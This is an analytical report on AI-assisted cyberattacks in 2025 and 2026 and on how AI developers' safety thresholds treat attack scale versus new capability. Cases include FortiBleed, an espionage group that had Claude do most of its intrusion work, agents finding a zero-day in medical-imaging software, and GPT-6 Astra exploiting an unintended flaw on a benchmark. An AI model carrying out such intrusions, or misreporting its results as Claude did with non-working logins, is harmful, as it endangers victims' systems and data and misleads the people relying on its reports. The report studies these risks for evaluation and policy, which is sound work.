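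The break-ins are clearly automation uplift, since people had been using scripts to guess weak passwords for years. The thefts inside the networks are harder to classify, because the attacker relied on free, well-known hacking programs but may have needed a model to explain how to use them.

The later campaign, FortiBleed, was far larger. Its earliest log entries date from 19 May, and a researcher found the stolen data in June. SpyCloud (2026), a company that tracks stolen passwords, examined the operators' servers and found that one program had combined 3,639 username-and-password pairs with 320,777 FortiGate login pages, for a total of 1,167,307,503 combinations. Mirai used the same method with a shorter list. SecurityWeek's *Fortinet Responds to FortiBleed Campaign* reports Fortinet's view that the operators used no new flaw, only guessing and logins from earlier incidents.

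The same operators also made about 2.1 billion password guesses against 163,650 database servers and got two right, so repetition gained them very little there.

### The AI in FortiBleed

SpyCloud found evidence of AI use in the FortiBleed campaign, although the campaign does not appear to have needed it. On the day the logs begin, one of the operators opened an account with Cursor, a program that uses AI to write code. Many of the group's own scripts have features typical of AI-written code, such as long explanations and numbered steps. SpyCloud notes that none of these features is proof by itself, but finds them convincing in combination with the Cursor account. The operators had also installed CyberStrike, an AI agent for testing network security.

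Most of the heavy work still ran on conventional software. The group guessed passwords by ordinary brute force and cracked stolen ones with a standard program on rented graphics processors.

AI may have contributed more to choosing victims. The operators sorted about 21,600 of them by annual revenue. According to a comment in one script, "agents" had collected revenue figures, which somebody then added by hand. SpyCloud presumes that these were AI agents. If so, AI was picking out the few victims worth individual attention, a job that Herley thought too expensive for most attackers. The operators went further with some victims, and copied 105 gigabytes of files from a Turkish defence contractor.

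### Why the counts differ

The published totals for FortiBleed range from four to more than 86,000, mainly because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 86,644 | Working logins, in the security company SOCRadar's later count |
| 73,932 | Firewall addresses in one file that the operators had exported |
| More than 30,000 | Compromised devices, in SOCRadar's first warning |
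| 21,632 | Internet domains in the exported file |
| 845 | Organisations on the list that the security company Huntress recognised as its partners |
| At least 4 | Organisations that the attackers had fully compromised |

The two figures for the exported file come from SpyCloud, and the others come from SecurityWeek's *FortiBleed* (2026). A working login lets an attacker in, but it doesn't show that anyone used it, so the figures 86,644 and four can both be right.

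The Hacker News (2026) reports an assessment that some of the working logins belong to accounts an intruder had already planted on the devices. The evidence is that the same username and password pairs opened firewalls at thousands of unrelated organisations. If so, those firewalls had already been compromised by some other method, and FortiBleed's guessing only rediscovered them.

The security researcher Kevin Beaumont estimated that the list covered about half of all internet-facing Fortinet firewalls. That would put the total at roughly 170,000, but the operators' own list of login pages had 320,777 entries, and the first list amounts to at most 27 per cent of that number. One device may have several login pages, or the two counts may use different methods.

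### Why the two campaigns are not an experiment

FortiBleed produced about 144 times as many working logins as the number of firewalls the earlier attacker compromised. That ratio doesn't measure the value of AI, because both groups used AI and differed in almost everything else. FortiBleed had several operators, three main servers, rented processors and a stock of older passwords. The earlier attacker worked alone or nearly so and tried to get deep into victims' networks, whereas the FortiBleed group seems to have wanted access to sell.

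The counts aren't comparable either. Amazon counted devices the attacker had entered, while SOCRadar counted logins that worked. An attacker who stops to explore each network will enter fewer networks, with or without a model.

In both campaigns, the attackers got in because of weak or reused passwords, so neither is evidence that AI gave them a new way through a firewall.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

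The Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught using Claude in 2025 was much more selective. That November, Anthropic reported that the group had targeted roughly 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. If that number was three to five, the success rate was 10 to 17 per cent. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude sometimes claimed to have logins that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

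Carrying out a large share of an attack is not by itself a sign of skill, as Mirai showed. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) do not dispute the critics' point that the group used ordinary tools. They see the novelty in how Claude chained the stages together, deciding for itself what to try next and which data to take.

A fixed program could not have made those decisions. But Klein thought the work would have needed about ten people without AI, and a state-sponsored group can presumably find them, so most of this group's gain was probably automation uplift.

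### What 832 banned accounts were doing

Guru and colleagues also looked at more ordinary misuse. They took 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched each account's use of Claude to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attack techniques.

| Use of Claude | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Writing malware | 560 | 67.3% |
| Moving from machine to machine inside a victim's network | 54 | 6.5% |

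Most of these people used the model to prepare attacks, by writing malicious programs and disguising them. Comparatively few used it once they were inside a network. This changed a little over the year, as finding valid accounts inside a compromised system became 8.9 per cent more common and phishing became 8.6 per cent less common.

In Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Guru and colleagues say 16 techniques might have suggested a mature, well-funded operation five years earlier. Anthropic takes this as a sign that AI can now do technical work for people who lack the knowledge to do it themselves.

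That would be reasoning uplift, but the evidence for it is indirect. The study counts what people used Claude for, and a novice who asks for help with 16 techniques may succeed at none of them. Amazon's attacker, for example, had AI-written plans for a wide range of techniques but failed at most of the difficult ones. A novice might also have managed several of the techniques without Claude, using a ready-made hacking kit.

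Anthropic also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. The score adds together how threatening the user seems, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. Guru and colleagues added these factors rather than multiplying them so that an account missing one would still get a meaningful score. For example, someone who builds working malware but has no known victim should still attract attention.

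This is reasonable for deciding which accounts to investigate first, but it makes the score a poor measure of uplift. An expert who attacks a power company may score highly even if the model barely helped. The rise from 33 to 56 per cent could therefore reflect more dangerous users as well as more help from the model. Guru and colleagues add that better detection may account for some of the rise.

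The espionage group got the maximum score of 100, though it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts did. Guru and colleagues conclude that the group was dangerous because its scaffold let Claude carry out one stage after another, which counting techniques misses. The catalogue has no entry for such a scaffold. A list of techniques also doesn't show how many targets an attacker used them on, so it is of limited use for measuring automation uplift too.

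The study may overstate how common long attacks are. Anthropic had banned more than 832 accounts but analysed only those with enough detail, and someone who spends weeks attacking a network through Claude leaves much more detail than someone who asks for one script.

### Cheap attacks on many companies

By autumn 2026, attackers were leaving much more of the work to agents. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) describes a hacker who used agents to attack more than 1,200 websites, starting on 25 September. Over the next few weeks, the agents breached about 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere. The hacker's AI bill was about $5,000, or roughly $4 per target and $50 per breach.

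At that price, an attacker profits if each breached company brings in more than $50 on average, after the cost of turning access into money.

These totals are strong evidence of scale. They do not show whether any of the 100 companies was breached through a previously unknown flaw, and attackers could have reached an 8 per cent success rate without one. The NCSC, which was monitoring similar attacks on British organisations that autumn, had seen only known weaknesses.

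In July, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described an attacker who divided the work differently and supplied the most important skill himself. OODA Loop's *Chinese-Speaking Threat Actor Harnesses AI Models for Autonomous Cyberattacks* reports that a DeepSeek model searched for targets and their weaknesses by itself, while the break-ins with confirmed effects came from the man's manual work. Unit 42's Andy Piazza said that AI had let the attacker "dramatically increase the speed and scale" of his campaigns, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*.

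### Attacks that used a new flaw

Reasoning uplift would be easier to recognise if an attacker's AI found a previously unknown flaw and the attacker then used it. In May 2026, Google reported the first such case it had identified. A criminal group had an exploit that got around two-factor authentication in a popular open-source program for managing computer systems, and planned to use it on a large scale. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* suggests that Google may have prevented the attack by discovering the plan. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that the group's own mistakes probably also got in the way.

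Google inferred AI's role from the exploit's code, without seeing the attackers' conversations with a model, according to Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026). The code contained unusually thorough comments and an invented severity rating. These are good signs that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that it also found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the exploit. Google nevertheless had high confidence that AI had helped with both. One reason to take that seriously is the type of flaw, a mistaken assumption in the program's login logic, which a fuzzer would probably have missed.

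The evidence is much better in a case that Amazon made public in November. Amazon had found an attacker's control panel open to the internet without a password. It contained his instructions to his AI agents and a history of what they had done. *Hackers’ AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) describes the campaign, which began on 8 September and lasted about 48 hours. The attacker gave the agents a list of university servers in East Asia to take over. Amazon linked him to China with moderate confidence.

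Most of the attempts failed. The agents spent about 16 hours on one university's database and tried more than 30,000 username and password combinations on another server, both without result.

The third target ran MONAI Label, a free program that researchers use to label medical scans. About 11 minutes after the agents began to map the target, they were exploiting a flaw in the software that its developers did not know about. They did not gain complete control of the server until a later session, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026). Amazon believes that the agents got into a second university in the same way but has not confirmed this.

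This is the clearest recorded example of an attacker's AI finding and using a zero-day, because the history shows that the agents chose the methods themselves. But the flaw was not a difficult one, since it belongs to a well-known type and the program requires no login by default. An experienced tester who thought to look might have found it just as quickly.

The attack fits the prediction by Carlini and colleagues that models would find easy flaws in minor products. Such products can also be slow to get repairs. The program's developers corrected the source code in October 2026, but by 21 November they had still not released a fixed version, and the most recent release dated from 2024. On 23 November, the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies until 26 November to deal with the flaw.

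Other incidents are similar to this one but don't show an agent finding the flaws. *AI Agent Chains Zammad Zero-Days To Take Over DIVD Systems in Seconds* (Paganini, 2026) reports that an AI agent used two zero-days to take over systems in seconds at DIVD, a Dutch organisation that warns others about flaws. The speed shows how well the agent could use the flaws, but somebody else may have found them. *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (Arghire, 2026) describes attackers whose agents turned flaws into working attacks, which is a different task from finding them.

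### When a defender's AI finds the flaw

Attackers can also benefit when other people use AI to find flaws. In October 2026, an OpenAI model found a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web (Sabin, 2026, *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*). Details leaked while people were still installing the fix, and attempts to exploit the flaw surged (Booth, 2026, *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster*). The same month, attackers were exploiting another flaw that AI had discovered, in a file-sharing program (Arghire, 2026, *Exploitation Hits Rejetto HFS Vulnerability Discovered by AI*).

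Neither kind of uplift describes this well, because the attackers may have had no model. For them, the flaw was an ordinary one-day. A test that compares people with and without AI would miss the effect, since both groups would read the same public announcement.

### How many flaws attackers exploit

If AI-found flaws were helping attackers on a large scale, the number of exploited flaws should rise. VulnCheck, a company that tracks both recorded flaws and evidence of their use in attacks, has the most detailed figures. Loupia (2026) reports in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* that the organisations that number new flaws recorded more than 100,000 between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck believes researchers found most of them with AI's help.

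Exploitation grew much more slowly than the number of recorded flaws, at least until June. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) counted 495 flaws for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of the year, 10 per cent more than in the previous six months. Recorded flaws rose 45 per cent over the same period.

| Measure | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
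| Newly exploited flaws as a share of newly recorded ones | 1.9% (first half) | 1.4% |
| Exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of publication | 28.9% | 23.4% |
| Median time from publication to exploitation | 120 days | 80 days |

The 2025 figure in the first row comes from VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). The share was as high as 2.7 per cent in late 2023 and has since declined to 1.4 per cent.

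A low share of exploited flaws can still be a large number. One per cent of 100,000 is as many flaws as 2 per cent of 50,000. VulnCheck (2026) counted 884 newly exploited flaws in 2025. If the share stayed at 1.4 per cent, 100,000 recorded flaws would include about 1,400 exploited ones. Defenders would also have to read through the other 98,600 to find them.

The share can also mislead because it is the number of flaws first exploited in a period divided by the number published in that period, and these are often different flaws. Attackers may take months or years to exploit a flaw, so a sudden rise in publications lowers the share at once, even if attackers later exploit the new flaws as often as the old ones.

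The second row of the table is more direct evidence about reasoning uplift. When attackers use a flaw before its publication, they have usually found it themselves or bought it from someone who did. They used about 116 such flaws in the first half of 2026, compared with an average of 128 per half-year in 2025, so there was no visible surge in attackers' own discoveries up to June. The shorter time to exploitation looks more like automation uplift, but it could also result from the large number of new flaws, which lowers the average age of those available to attack.

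Garrity also traced 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, about the same as the overall share. With so few cases, the true figure could be from about 0.7 to 2.2 per cent. These flaws are on the list because a researcher reported them and mentioned AI. Attackers don't report the flaws their models find, so the 1.3 per cent is weak evidence of what those models can find.

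Google's figures suggest faster growth. *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) reports Google's finding that exploitation had grown by almost 100 per cent. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports its finding that monthly disclosures had doubled. If both roughly doubled, the share of disclosed flaws that were exploited would have stayed about the same, even as their number doubled. Part of the difference may be timing, because Google published its study on 30 September and VulnCheck's detailed count stops in June. VulnCheck's 495 exploited flaws were 1.4 per cent of those recorded in the first half of the year, which implies a total of about 35,000. The other 65,000 were recorded in the next four and a half months, so the monthly rate more than doubled after the period Garrity studied.

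Markovic adds that half of the AI-discovered flaws in Google's study let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, which is among the most useful abilities an attacker can gain from a flaw. Garrity found no sign that attackers preferred AI-discovered flaws, but attackers had had little time to use them.

### What incident records cannot show

Nearly all the detailed cases came to light because the attacker was careless or used a company's service. Amazon found the first firewall attacker's files, and later the university attacker's control panel, open to anyone on the internet. The FortiBleed operators also left their data exposed. Anthropic could study the espionage group and the 832 accounts because they used Claude. A careful group that runs an open-weight model on its own computers would be much less likely to appear in these records.

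Some attacks are also easier to notice than others. Nobody can make a billion password guesses without being noticed, but an intruder who uses an unknown flaw once, against one company, may never set off an alarm. Incident records will therefore tend to show more automation uplift than reasoning uplift, even if the two are equally common. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that its count of zero-days in 2025 may be incomplete and may change as investigators discover past incidents.

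AI's role in a confirmed attack is often uncertain. Investigators of the May exploit and of FortiBleed judged it partly from the style of the code, which an attacker can change by deleting the comments. Many of the organisations that publish these cases also sell AI or protection against it, and a story about autonomous hackers gets more attention than one about weak passwords. These incentives are a reason to look closely at what the organisations counted, but not to dismiss their reports, since Amazon and SpyCloud both included details that make the attackers look less impressive.

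The hardest thing to establish is what the attacker would have done without AI. Amazon judged that its firewall attacker would previously have needed a much larger and more skilled team. He could also have bought access. In June a seller called SantaAd, whom SpyCloud considers the likely source of FortiBleed, offered access to nearly 7,000 Fortinet devices at a starting price of $25,000, and later $60,000. Even the higher price is less than $9 per device, so access to 600 firewalls might have cost about $5,000 if the seller had been willing to sell only some of them. Compared with buying access, using AI saved the attacker some money and perhaps the trouble of finding a seller.

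The university attack raises the same question about skill. Nobody has publicly identified the man who gave the agents their list of servers, so it is unclear whether the agents saved an expert an afternoon's work on MONAI Label or found a flaw for a novice who could not have found it himself.

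## How companies' safety thresholds treat scale and new capability

AI developers have to decide how to release a model before incident records can show how criminals use it. Most of the largest developers have published safety frameworks that set thresholds, which are levels of capability at which they promise stronger safeguards. A cyber threshold can cover a model that enables more attacks, new kinds of attack, or either.

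The Frontier Model Forum lists its members' cyber thresholds in its report on cyber risk. The wording of OpenAI's two levels, High and Critical, comes from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Threshold | What the model could do | More attacks or new ones | Baseline named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Enable a moderately skilled person to discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | New | Other public research and tools |
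| Anthropic | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | Either | None |
| Google DeepMind | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | Either | None |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Break into a well-protected company network automatically | Either | None |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Find and exploit critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders can fix them | New | None |
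| Meta, Cyber 3 | Cause widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud | More | None |
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks | Mainly more | None |
| OpenAI, Critical | Exploit zero-days in many well-protected systems, or carry out novel attacks, without human help | New | None |

Some of these documents have changed recently. Anthropic substantially rewrote its policy in February 2026, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July. The threshold changes listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concern AI research and biological and chemical weapons. The Forum's wording for Anthropic may predate the rewrite, and Amazon, Google and Meta may also have revised their policies since the Forum described them. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development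 in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it needed a broader approach and would develop its framework further. It still used the 2025 definition of Critical in September.

### Where the wording separates the two kinds

The Forum finds two ideas behind most of the thresholds: a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and a model that carries out a whole attack by itself. Neither corresponds to reasoning uplift or automation uplift. The first includes both kinds, because it covers savings in expertise, resources or time. The second doesn't require new skill, since Mirai ran nearly the whole attack chain by itself in 2016.

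Several companies' thresholds also require that the target be well protected. Meta's example is a network with every update installed and a second check on logins. This condition partly serves as a baseline, because scripts that guess factory passwords would fail against such a network. But the Forum notes that companies have not agreed on what counts as good protection.

OpenAI comes closest to separating the two kinds of uplift. In its framework, it reserves High for capabilities that significantly increase existing risks, and Critical for those that create a "qualitatively new threat vector". It expects a High model to increase "the volume of existing cyberattacks", but considers novel attacks more serious because they are rare and hard to predict.

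The division is less clear in the details, because a model can also reach High by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws, which would be reasoning uplift for a novice. In December 2025 OpenAI described High models as ones that can develop working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems or help with complex, stealthy intrusions. By that description, Critical differs from High mainly in how many systems the model can break into and how little human help it needs.

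OpenAI was also worried about scale at the time. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports the company's concern that models able to work alone for longer would make brute-force attacks easier. OpenAI's models had improved from 27 to 76 per cent on a capture-the-flag test in three months.

Microsoft, another Forum member, pays more attention to who the attacker is. Its highest level covers both unskilled people who could exploit major flaws with a model's help and well-funded experts who could develop new ways to attack hardened targets. Most frameworks concentrate on unskilled attackers, although the Forum points out that the most skilled attackers may be able to do the most harm.

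### Moving and fixed baselines

Amazon's threshold requires uplift "beyond other publicly available research or tools", so the baseline rises as public tools improve. Once a capable open-weight model is available, a new Amazon model of similar ability provides little additional uplift. This standard is reasonable for deciding on a single release, because withholding the new model would deprive attackers of little.

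The drawback is that risk can build up in small steps. Suppose each of five releases raises attackers' success rate by a tenth over the previous one. No single increase looks alarming, but by the fifth release the success rate is 61 per cent higher than at the start. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which they warn could weaken standards across the industry over time.

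OpenAI chooses which risks to track by asking whether people could already have caused the same harm with the tools that existed at a fixed date, such as 2021. A harm counts as new if the same attackers could not have caused it then at the same scale and cost, so automation uplift qualifies. For example, if breaking into a thousand companies would have taken 50 experts in 2021 and one person can now do it with a model, OpenAI's test treats this as new even if every technique is old.

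This test applies to whole areas of risk rather than to individual models. OpenAI's High threshold for biological weapons mentions the tools of 2021, but its cyber thresholds do not. A fixed baseline also becomes less useful as models improve, because eventually every new model exceeds it, even one that adds no capability beyond last year's model.

The Forum suggests testing whether a model is significantly better than other available resources at five tasks that hold attackers back:

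- planning an attack
- finding a new zero-day exploit
- developing complex malware
- gaining wider access inside a system
- attacking a well-protected target without human help

The list is sensible, but the result depends on which resources the evaluator chooses. A model could be much better than a search engine at planning an attack but no better than last year's open-weight models.

### How OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra

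OpenAI's decision on GPT-6 Astra shows how a developer judges whether test results meet a threshold. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, as reported in *Path to Astra* (2026). It released Astra two days later with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a public account of its tests and safeguards.

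Some of the evidence came from benchmarks. OpenAI was wary of Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench because in one task the model failed to exploit the intended flaw and instead used a different one it had seen in training. On a rebuilt version with 20 newer flaws, Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and exploited two zero-days that OpenAI had not known were there.

OpenAI's experts then asked Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system kernel, both widely used. The model had the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 sub-agents. The experts supervised it for safety, but OpenAI did not allow them to offer ideas or steer the model's research.

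Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts found their copy lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke into the operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's access.

These tests are good evidence of new capability in the model, because the flaws were unknown and the experts did not supply the ideas. But OpenAI does not report giving a fuzzer or a human team the same targets and time. Skilled teams find zero-days in browsers and operating systems, so Astra might give them only automation uplift.

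The system card mainly compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's tests for new capability do not separate reasoning uplift from automation uplift. One benchmark requires models to work out how programs function without seeing their source code. With up to four attempts per task, Astra solved 99.2 per cent and Sol 68.7 per cent, and Astra used about a quarter as many tokens. The higher score suggests greater skill, while the lower token use makes each attempt cheaper. OpenAI also combined skill and efficiency when it analysed possible attackers, considering whether Astra reduces the "expertise, time, cost, or operational effort" they need.

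Whether Astra met the full wording of the threshold is harder to judge, because Critical requires zero-day exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems" and OpenAI's experts tested one browser and one operating system. Irregular ran a broader set of 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of them and Sol 34, with successful attacks on browsers, phones and cloud databases. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges, and most of the medium and hard ones also remained unsolved.

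The system card does not explain how many systems count as "many", or why OpenAI's experts saw Astra defeat hardened targets when Irregular did not. The two groups may have used different standards of protection or allowed different amounts of time. OpenAI had good reason to choose the higher rating anyway, because wrongly calling a dangerous model safe could do far more damage than restricting a model unnecessarily. Later evidence also supports its decision. A model can reach Critical by carrying out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, and in December AISI reported that Astra had completed its hardened range in every run that finished.

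Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and at first limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. It warned that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate defensive work.

OpenAI designed those safeguards with three catastrophes in mind: an exploit that spreads by itself across a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial systems that costs billions of dollars. All three are single large disasters. The list doesn't include thefts from ten thousand small firms, which could cost as much in total. Many of the same safeguards would still hinder a thief, since a model that refuses to write an exploit against a power station will probably refuse to write one against a small firm.

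### Total harm or new capability

Google DeepMind words its threshold in terms of how much harm a model would add, which avoids the distinction between scale and new capability. The argument for this approach is that a company that loses its customer records is harmed just as much whether the attacker used an old flaw or a zero-day. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* attributes most of the added harm in its estimate to the least skilled attackers, who rely mainly on phishing and fraud, so a test for zero-days would miss nearly all of that harm.

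A threshold on total harm needs a baseline, which is the harm expected without the model. Without one, a company would attribute to the model damage that scripts already do. Google DeepMind's wording refers to "additional expected harm", which excludes attacks that would have happened anyway. A harm threshold does not need to separate automation uplift from reasoning uplift.

The main difficulty is estimating the harm before release. The Forum says that thresholds based on risk most directly measure what matters but are hard to apply reliably, which is one reason most companies use capability instead. The experts in SaferAI's study disagreed much more about the number of attacks than about their chances of success. Google DeepMind's wording also gives no figure for "severe", so analysts who agreed on the estimate could still disagree on whether the model had crossed the threshold.

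A threshold on new capability is easier to test than one on scale. OpenAI needed 41 hours of Astra's work to learn that the model could break into the public version of a browser, but a test that short could not have shown how many companies criminals would attack with it. A threshold on new capability also does not restrict a model that only writes the scripts attackers already have, which matters to the many programmers who use the same model for ordinary work.

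A threshold for zero-days can miss a great deal of harm. The hacker whose agents breached about 100 companies in autumn 2026 may not have needed any new flaws. RAND's trial suggested that AI can also help novices get started. A model that leads many more people to try easy attacks could do serious damage without coming near the threshold.

OpenAI's two levels are a reasonable compromise, because High covers scale and Critical covers novelty. Their weakness is that they have no further level for scale. A model that lets a gang attack ten times as many companies would be High, and so would one that lets it attack a thousand times as many. Neither would become Critical unless it could also do something new. Meta's separate threshold for fraud has a similar limit, because Meta doesn't specify how much economic damage counts as widespread.

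Even a well-chosen threshold protects people only if the promised safeguards work. The review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expresses moderate worry about the thresholds, especially the cyber ones. It also says the framework is not much of a commitment, because it generally does not specify how confident OpenAI must be in its safeguards.

### What the rules require

These frameworks began as voluntary promises, but EU and California laws now refer to them. Companies can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Stelling and colleagues explain that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets certain risk management standards. California requires large developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

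OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines cyber offence as enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", either by making it easier for attackers to get started or by increasing the impact they can have. Its examples include automated discovery of flaws and "attack scaling", so both automation uplift and reasoning uplift can count. But if an attack must be both large-scale and sophisticated, the definition would exclude one like Mirai, which was enormous but unsophisticated.

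The document also divides cyber capability into three tiers. The lowest tier includes material help with known methods of attack, and one of its examples is a coordinated campaign against several organisations. AI's help to the attacker who broke into more than 600 firewalls in early 2026 might therefore belong in this tier.

The middle tier uses much of the wording of High, but its examples describe a model that both increases the volume of existing attacks and shows "technical novelty". If OpenAI treats these examples as requirements, a model that only increased volume would not reach the middle tier, even though it could be High under the *Preparedness Framework*. If they are only illustrations, the two documents are consistent. The top tier repeats the definition of Critical.

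The two documents also set different levels for serious harm. The *Preparedness Framework* covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The governance document covers much smaller disasters, with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, but only if they result from "a single incident". Phishing fits that definition poorly because each successful attack would be a separate incident, and at the $10,000 per success that Anterola and colleagues assume, it would take 100,000 of them to reach $1 billion.

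Vague wording also makes the rules hard to enforce. Stelling and colleagues, at SaferAI, scored 12 companies' frameworks in 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34 per cent. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would violate the California law. A regulator would struggle to prove that a company had ignored "significant" uplift if the company had never said how much uplift counted as significant.

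Outsiders cannot fully check the evidence. OpenAI withheld the names of the products Astra broke into, their exact settings and the details of the exploits, and it left parts of its internal report on safeguards out of the system card. It had good reason, since publishing the details could have helped attackers before the makers fixed the flaws. But without them, independent researchers cannot check how well protected the browser was or test whether a fuzzer would have found the same flaws in the same version.
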